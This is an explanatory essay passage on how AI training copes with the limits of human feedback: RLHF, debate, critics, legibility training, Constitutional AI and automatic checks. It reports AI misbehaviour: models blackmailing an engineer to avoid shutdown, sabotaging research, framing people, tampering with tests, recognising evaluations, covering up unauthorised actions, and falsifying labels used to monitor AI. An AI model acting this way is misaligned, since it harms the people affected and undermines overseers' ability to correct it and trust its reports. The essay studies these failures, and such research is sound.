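P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 1/2

The formula does not include the programs' real quality. Raters choose each program half the time, whether the security hole is trivial or lets an attacker empty the user's bank account.

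The reward model then has to choose a gap d between the two rewards. Since half the choices go each way, its average loss is

L(d) = ½ log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ log(1 + exp(d))

Suppose raters can't tell a safe program from one with a hidden hole, so they pick each half the time. If d is the safe program's reward minus the other's, the reward model's average loss per comparison is smallest when d is 0, at about 0.69. It rises to 1.13 when d is 2. Training therefore pushes the two rewards together, and collecting ten times as many comparisons would only bring them closer. When the rewards are equal, the final stage of RLHF doesn't favour either program. If 30% of the starting model's programs were safe and the rest had holes that nobody could see, 30% would still be safe after ideal training.

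Raters usually have some clue about quality, and even a faint one can help unless a more visible feature favors the worse output. If raters spot the hole in the unsafe program in 10% of comparisons and guess in the rest, the safe program wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, ideal training then raises the share of safe programs from 30% to 76%. But if the unsafe programs are also tidier, and tidiness adds 0.3 to the reward, the same training lowers the share of safe programs to 14%.

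### Correct answers that look wrong

Raters may also recognise that two answers differ but prefer the worse one because it is more familiar. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, warns that raters may mark down correct answers they don't understand. Such ratings do more harm than random ones, because training then moves the model away from the better answer.

Suppose a model solves 20% of problems by an unusual method that is better than the standard one, but raters prefer the standard method 60% of the time. With β set to 0.1, ideal training cuts the share of unusual solutions from 20% to about 0.4%. An overseer who rejected AlphaGo's baffling move against Lee Sedol would likewise have suppressed a good but unusual choice.

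Distrusting unfamiliar answers is often sensible. If four out of five unfamiliar answers from a weak model are wrong, a rater who marks them all down will usually be right. The same habit leads to more mistakes as models improve and more of the unfamiliar answers are correct.

AI judges can make a similar mistake. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that AI judges, and even AI-written grading criteria, undervalued expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose. Training on those judgments would teach a model to write worse. The paper also argues that non-experts' preferences can't certify expert quality, which is true if the non-experts can judge only from the text.

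### Written critiques

The simplest kind of help is a list of possible faults. To test this, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each summary answered a question about a text, such as where a story was set. The researchers asked people to find as many faults as they could, and showed some of them eight criticisms written by a model.

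People with this help found about 50% more faults. They found something wrong with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and gave those summaries lower ratings. People might have been accepting bad criticisms, so the team also tested misleading summaries that people had written with a deliberate flaw. Even with help, raters found the planted flaw only 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The share of criticisms that were valid was about the same with and without help.

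Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Larger models wrote better criticisms, even of their own answers, although those answers were harder to fault. But the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them did not clearly narrow as models grew. A model may therefore have information about an error that never reaches the rater.

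Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then trained a critic, CriticGPT, partly on how well its comments caught them. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the models' criticisms to the human ones 63% of the time.

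CriticGPT also invented bugs. People who worked with it wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented problems, so the people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

The team then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer agreed that it deserved a substantially lower rating. The figure was 6% when a second rater re-rated "flawless" answers without help. The critic can therefore direct people to answers worth another look. But because the 24% covers only answers the critic had already flagged, the comparison doesn't show that help makes people four times better at finding faults.

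McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with the critic's help produce a better model. They warned that critics might remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that a complex bug may span many lines and be hard to explain. Their code samples were short, unlike the large projects that agents now work on.

Jain and colleagues point out in their 2025 fact-checking study that people find it harder to add value where the AI alone is already more accurate. They tested ten forms of AI assistance on the sentences where the AI rater was least confident. Assistance made people more accurate on those sentences, but the type of assistance mattered.

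### Debate

In a debate, a second AI system has a reason to expose the first one's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses consultancy to imitate ordinary RLHF, where raters hear only one side.

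In many early experiments, judges answered questions about short stories they had not read, while the debaters could quote from the text. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), stronger AI judges reached 75.6% accuracy after a debate, compared with 92.5% for a better-informed expert judge. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar result from other research, in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so made more mistakes.

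That is encouraging for debate, because training will make models more persuasive. But a judge who hasn't read the story may benefit mainly from the quotations. Carro and colleagues report that when judges can see everything the debaters see, debate has not consistently worked better than letting the judges answer alone. The same problem arises with a long proof, where the rater can see every line but needs help understanding the proof.

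More recent experiments have tested people on factual disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that every kind of judge it tested was more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated particular people were right more often.

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, using scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims in three short turns each. About half the judges started with a correct belief about the general subject and half with a mistaken one. They chose between the two claims before and after the debate:

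| What judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser and judged alone | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, with a weighted vote of the group | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The gains for judges working alone and for the weighted vote were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for both), but the gain on related claims was not. Some of the improvement could have happened even if the debates taught people nothing, because judges who start at 41% would rise to about 50% by guessing. The percentages suggest that 92 people read a debate and judged alone, and 53 were right. A group that guessed would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The larger gain from voting is stronger evidence, but 65% accuracy would still be a poor basis for approving anything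 dangerous.

People can also be manipulated. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied debates in which one debater's case exploited a cognitive bias. Of the judges who did not base their decision on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories, 63% sided with that debater. Judges who mentioned a bias in their explanations were no better at resisting it. Of the eight judges who did rely on inconsistencies, only two sided with the debater who exploited the bias. This suggests that raters should look for contradictions, but eight people are too few to show that this would work.

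Results with AI judges are also mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models tested, cutting the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points.

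In the two combinations where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. This explanation for the failures is tentative because there were only five combinations, but developers can test in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate while using fewer resources.

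Debate's adversarial format may not suit every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but two stronger judges did about 3% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to check a few agreed steps than to choose between two skilful arguments.

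Researchers have also begun to use debate for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary AI feedback. Carro and colleagues describe another experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debate therefore now works as a training method, but people still make too many errors as judges for it to guarantee good ratings on hard questions.

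In everyday use, a person often has only one model's answer and no opponent to criticise it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses this case in terms of how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a false claim survives each check 40% of the time, counting the person's own mistakes. If the checks are independent, it survives five of them only 1% of the time. But if a true claim fails each check 5% of the time, the person will wrongly reject it 23% of the time after five checks. And if all five checks miss the same kind of error, the last four don't help catch it.

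### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also change the outputs instead of helping the raters. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained an OpenAI model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

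The remedy uses a small model, the verifier, as a stand-in for a person. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do.
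3. The new solutions, including the misleading ones, go into the verifier's training for the next round.

Prover-verifier training aims to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every incorrect one (soundness), so that a prover can't convince it with a solution that only looks correct. As the training rounds went on, people checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, although no one had rated the solutions for clarity during training.

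Training for legibility somewhat reduced the model's accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The model improved about half as much as it had when trained only for correctness, but people could check its work as well as they could the starting model's. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% with legibility training and 80% with training only for correctness.

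A less accurate model could be safer if people catch a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and people catch half of its mistakes, while another is right 60% of the time and people catch 90% of its mistakes. Undetected mistakes then make up 10% of the first model's answers and 4% of the second's. The second model would be better for calculating drug doses, where someone can reject an answer and ask again. The first might be better for suggesting ideas that somebody will test anyway.

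Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easier to check, while keeping the same answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their own version of the original method reached 22.3%, though they suspect this was partly because it didn't let the model reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

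Both methods need problems with known answers, and both experiments used school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues found that training became unstable when the verifier was extremely small, with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, and that solutions remained hard for people to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. It is unclear whether any verifier could stand in for a person whose abilities are far below the prover's.

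The problem this research set out to solve has persisted. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) argues that when a model that answers questions about images is trained only for accuracy, its remaining errors can become harder for people to spot, even when they can look at the image. The researchers measured how accurately people checked answers to different questions, then trained a model to be as accurate as possible while limiting the kinds of error people tend to miss.

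### Learning more than the supervisor can judge

If people can't check an answer even with help, a model might still learn from their judgments of answers that are easier to check. A strong model may already represent the difference between safe and unsafe code because it has read so much of both. Imperfect ratings might be enough to show it which kind people want. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

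Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

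The supervisor is the small model, the student is the larger model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the same larger model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When a model roughly as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. A training method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred, as a reward model does, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further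 methods.

The student can do better than its supervisor because some of the supervisor's mistakes are hard to imitate. It may still copy mistakes that follow an easily learned pattern. In the preference task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best point would have helped, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

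Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human thinking in detail, which could make human errors easier to imitate than those of a small model. The pretraining data for their student models also included many examples of people doing these tasks well. A future model might have no such examples of superhuman work, so its best abilities could be harder to bring out.

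Later work has clarified these limits but has not removed them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical bounds on the student's errors and found that the main limits are the supervisor's quality and what the training rewards. It also found that training too long on weak labels does harm. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models trained on a weaker model's labels. On familiar data, these often nearly matched reward models trained on the true labels. Their accuracy fell substantially on preferences from a different source, for example when a model trained on HelpSteer3 predicted the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

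Developers would most want weak-to-strong generalisation on tasks that people can't judge, and those tasks are likely to differ from the ones used to collect ratings. This is a serious problem because good results on familiar data are little evidence of whether the model has learned what people want or only patterns specific to one dataset.

### Proofs that nobody has to read in full

Mathematicians can establish that a proof is correct without anyone having to follow the argument. An author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier step. The checker can be a fairly small program that mathematicians use for thousands of proofs, so they have much better grounds for trusting it than for trusting a single referee.

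AI systems produced several important proofs of this kind in 2026. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. In December, Anthropic's Claude settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem by constructing a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed proof checkers.

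These results show that people can know an output is correct without understanding it unaided. A developer could reward a model for such proofs even if no rater could follow them.

People still have to understand what the checker has confirmed. Suppose someone wants proof that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a checker will accept a proof that it does. Reading a one-page statement is much easier than reading a 500-page proof, but a mistake in the statement can make the proof useless.

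Most work that people want from AI also cannot be stated as a theorem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that short mathematical answers, executable code and some puzzles can easily be checked automatically. Open-ended writing, such as a eulogy, often has neither a single right answer nor a rule for recognising a good one, so evaluating it still depends on human preferences or on models that imitate them.

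### When understanding is the goal

Even in mathematics, people may want more than a correct proof. On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

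Proofs were a good proxy for understanding while people had to find them themselves. Someone who spent ten years on a problem usually learned why the obvious approaches failed and developed ideas that others could use elsewhere. A machine can supply the proof without passing any of that on. Critics make a similar complaint about ratings. In both cases, a measure that used to accompany something valuable may stop doing so when a system pursues it directly.

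A true answer can still be valuable when few people understand the proof. In November, Anthropic published machine-checked results on lattice cryptography, which is meant to protect data from quantum computers. Anyone who relies on that protection has reason to care whether an attack works, however obscure the mathematics. But the machine check did not show how serious the threat was. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break two important US standards and that the move to post-quantum cryptography should continue.

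A proof checker accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is deep or pointless. It also cannot detect a failure to credit earlier work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), who were members of the outside committee that accepted *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said the proof had not properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

Somebody has to decide which results are worth having, and this may require more understanding than checking that they are correct. A mathematician can accept a theorem because a computer has checked it, but has to be able to follow the proof, or at least a good explanation of it, to judge whether it contains an idea that would help with other problems. For people who want to learn from a proof, clarity is part of what makes it good, and they are the ones who can say whether they have understood it.

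## Whether AI feedback, written principles and automatic checks avoid these limits

Developers can replace human ratings by asking a model to judge outputs, training a model on written principles or letting a program calculate the score, but people still write the principles and the program, and they decide whether the resulting model is fit to release. Even when a computer checks proofs, for example, somebody has to decide which theorems are worth proving. How much these substitutes improve on ratings depends largely on whether people can do this remaining work better than they could rate outputs.

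### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles for judging answers. One favours the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The team started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, so it would assist with almost anything. The first stage used the model to correct itself:

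1. The team gave the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model obliged.
2. The team picked a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its own answer. The model pointed out that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrote the answer in light of the criticism.
4. The team repeated the criticism and rewriting until it had four revisions.
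5. It then trained a fresh model, which had only learned to predict text, on the revisions and on helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

The models' criticisms were often inaccurate. One criticism was that an answer about shoplifting was too intense for young children, though nobody had mentioned children. The rewritten answers were still usually less harmful, and the larger models did almost as well when they rewrote answers without criticizing them first.

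The second stage was RLHF with an AI rater. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model read both, along with a principle chosen at random, and answered a multiple-choice question about which was better. The team used the probability p that it gave to answer A as the label. For a reward gap d between A and B, the reward model's loss is then

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

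where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater picks A. The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, so a label of 80% teaches a gap of about 1.4. A label of 100% would keep pushing the gap wider, and labels of that kind gave much worse results.

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, it became nearly certain of every choice. The team therefore capped its confidence at 60%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.4 between the two answers' scores. Without the cap, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. An AI rater's overconfidence can pass into the model it trains, and here people had to notice and correct it.

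### The human judgments that remained

Constitutional AI replaced human judgments of which answer was less harmful with 182,831 comparisons made by a feedback model. The team mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still provided about 43% of the reward model's data. People had also written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and the helpful model that wrote the revisions had been trained on human ratings.

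Crowd workers also judged the new assistant significantly less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and not much less helpful. The older assistant often gave a stock refusal to sensitive questions, while the new one almost always explained its objection.

This comparison may overstate the AI rater's advantage. The crowd workers in the final test had instructions to prefer a thoughtful explanation to an evasive reply. The people whose labels had trained the older assistant had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues think their choices probably rewarded evasion. Human raters with the newer instructions might have done as well as the AI. But they would have had to produce a new set of labels, whereas a developer using written principles can edit a sentence and rerun the labelling.

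The team edited its principles after finding that too much training made the assistant preachy. The assistant scolded people or added a phrase such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. It had learned habits that the AI rater scored highly but that helped nobody, which is reward hacking. Principles that discouraged overreaction seemed to help, though the team judged this only by reading samples.

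### Teaching the rules and the reasons

In Constitutional AI, the principles guide the self-criticism and the AI rater, but the finished assistant doesn't have to know them. Deliberative alignment, a method from Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, teaches the model the rules. First, the model receives a request with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, selects the best examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the selected examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with a judge that scores the answers against the policy.

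For example, a model asked to forge a doctor's note might recall that the policy forbids fraud but allows general information, and then explain how to get a real note. The method doesn't need people to write or rate the example answers, but someone still has to write a policy that handles such cases sensibly.

Anthropic has tested whether a model learns more from reasons than from examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests with fictional scenarios in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of chats without tool use. The researchers think that when a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI. Consistent with this, the models misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name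 other than Claude.

The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, all written by Claude, and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, and the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
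| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most informative because the training differed so much from the tests. In the training data, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet the model behaved better when it faced one itself. It also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the test scores but did not improve behaviour on separate audits.

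Much of the benefit came from the written constitution. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then revised it using the relevant section of the constitution. Without that revision, the misalignment rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried using the reward model from RLHF to choose which examples to train on. This did even worse than the training that cut misalignment only to 15%, and they suspect that the reward model was a poor measure of how an agent should behave in such situations. This is good evidence for the critics, because ratings that had worked for chats gave little guidance about blackmail.

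In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A model trained to give good reasons might only learn to sound virtuous. The LessWrong post *load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis* argues that a model's talk about its own virtue helps only if it reads as sincere, and warns against rewarding a shallow performance aimed at the reward model. The blackmail tests partly address this worry because they scored what the model did as well as what it wrote, but they are less reassuring if the model could tell it was being tested.

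### How far the training carries over

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cites work by Anthropic showing that the model scored 0% for misalignment partly because it recognised the tests. A low misalignment score is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless developers also check whether the model suspected it was being tested.

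Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Seven months after that study, Jack Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

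These two accounts from the same company are compatible, because training on reasons could be the best method available and still leave large gaps. Kutasov and colleagues showed that reasons carry over better than bare examples in experiments on older, mostly smaller models. Lindsey was giving his judgment of how well alignment training works overall, not a measured rate.

The gaps are also getting harder to see. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. With deliberative alignment, a developer who reads a model's reasoning about the rules may therefore be seeing less of what determined its answer.

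OpenAI's latest revision of its written principles responds to a related problem. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

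The revision implies that written rules, like ratings, can't cover every situation. Broad values cover more situations than detailed rules, but they leave more for the model to interpret. For example, a user who asks for blunt criticism of a first novel may want honesty, or may be about to give up writing, and a principle that calls for both honesty and care doesn't determine which should count for more.

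Examples could help with such cases, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the added ones have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He calls the old version solid and the new one similar. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting, says that OpenAI acknowledged its models don't yet reliably follow the document and was exploring new training methods to help them absorb the principles.

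### Scores from automatic checks

Verifiable rewards avoid the need to interpret principles during training. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, runs a test suite on its code, or runs a proof checker on its formal proof. The reward is usually 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails, so training requires neither human ratings of the output nor a reward model to predict them.

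In one common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25. Training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every attempt counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

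An automatic check covers only what somebody could specify. Tests can confirm that a booking system refuses to sell the same seat twice, but not that customers will find it pleasant to use, and they will miss a security hole unless somebody thought to test for one. Developers can extend automatic checks by having a model grade answers against criteria that experts have written, but the score then depends on the model's judgment too.

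Automatic checks can also reward cheating, because a program that solves the problem and a program that tampers with the tests both earn a reward of 1. If a model tampers in 1% of its attempts and solves the problem honestly in 50%, about 2% of the passes are cheats. If it still tampers in 1% of attempts on a harder problem but solves it honestly in only 0.1%, 91% of the passes are cheats, and training will mostly teach it to tamper. Developers who give their models harder problems therefore need checks that are harder to fool.

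Teaching a model principles is unlikely to solve this problem by itself. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Developers also have to make those rewards consistent with the constitution.

### What users notice and AI judges miss

If AI judges recognised every fault that people do, developers could drop human feedback without losing information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests whether they do, using corrections people make during chats. Earlier research had found such remarks too noisy to be much use.

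The researchers took 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3. A Gemini model made four versions of each answer, planting an error in a different way each time, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, the model removed the condition from a command to delete a website's inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. The same model wrote imitation user complaints that explained how to fix the errors. The researchers also took 1,000 real complaints from public collections of chats, leaving out complaints about matters of taste, such as one from a user who had wanted a vegan recipe.

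Two models then tried to improve each answer, once with the complaint and once without. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each new version dealt with the complaint. In a separate test, the judge saw the two versions side by side, without the complaint, and said which was better or called a tie:

| Errors and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed version when only feedback led to a fix |
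|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Both models improved a little even when told only that something was wrong. More strikingly, the judge often failed to prefer the repaired answer. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix alone also tended to be hard for a stronger model in the same family to judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's answers, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix by itself and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback.

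Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that an AI judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revisions made without user feedback to those made with it, even though the revisions without feedback contained more errors. Those revisions also focused more on style, and the researchers think the judge was biased towards such changes. A developer who relied on this judge might conclude that user feedback wasn't worth collecting.

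The study's title overstates its results. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by a planted error, it preferred the original at least 96% of the time, so it could detect most of these errors. It overlooked them when the two answers also differed in many other ways, as answers in real training usually do.

The complaints about planted errors also came from a model that, unlike real users, knew what it had changed. The results for real complaints avoid this problem but are less reliable. The judge counted a revision as a success if it did what the user asked, and users can be wrong. On 63 of these cases, a human check agreed with the judge only weakly (kappa = 0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore have been sensible preferences for a better answer. The researchers also used the feedback only to revise answers, not to train a model, though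 they expect the finding to hold for training.

The study is decent evidence that AI judges share blind spots with the models they judge, but weaker evidence about how much real users could add. Users who have run the code have one clear advantage over a judge that has only read it, because they know whether it crashed.

### Limited guidance and mistakes

With AI feedback, the number of judgments is no longer a serious limit. Anthropic turned 16 principles into 182,831 comparisons, and could have produced more with more computing. But more comparisons can't supply guidance that is missing from both the principles and the judging model. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles used for revisions had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. This suggests that much of the harmlessness came from the model's existing idea of harm, which it had learned from human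 writing and human ratings.

AI can also take over some of the search for better training. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public tests of 10 kinds of alignment failure, such as violating people's privacy. It found a fix for all 10 without making the models less capable. Good tests then become the scarce resource. Anthropic notes that it is enormously difficult to measure whether alignment research has succeeded, while existing tests measure common failures.

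AI judges don't get tired or careless, but their mistakes are more likely to be systematic. A company that uses one model as its judge has, in effect, a single rater for every comparison, and that rater may have unexpected biases. Qureshi summarises an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, who found that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. A similar bias in a judge would push all the labels on that subject in the same direction.

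Developers could instead use several judges, or human and AI judges together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* explains why this may help less than it seems. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail in one case in 10 billion. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance is still 10%. Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes, and some AI judges will defend a choice they never made, as people do. Human raters are useful partly because they make mistakes in different cases than AI models do.

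An AI judge might also give wrong labels on purpose. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 describe leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. Constitutional AI depends on the judge trying to apply the principles, so developers who use it have to test whether the judge does this, using cases where people already know the right label.

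The people who write the principles make mistakes too, and each mistake affects more comparisons than a single rater's error. Anthropic drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, so one badly worded principle would guide about 11,400 of them. But outsiders can read and criticise 16 sentences, while nobody can read 100,000 ratings and summarise them. Bai and colleagues chose their principles fairly casually and wanted a wider group to rewrite them later. A mistake in a test suite can also affect many results, and a model rewarded for finding such mistakes will search for them much more thoroughly than a critic would.

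### Consequences, exposure and understanding

None of the substitutes for human feedback inherently accounts for later consequences. AI judges and test suites, like human raters, usually evaluate an output before anyone has acted on it. The new Model Spec instructs models to consider foreseeable consequences, but this doesn't help with those they can't foresee. AI can simulate later outcomes for a rater, as in the experiments with shopping assistants, but the ratings then depend on the simulation. A user who reports that the code deleted every account provides feedback closer to hindsight, which a developer would lose if it stopped listening to users.

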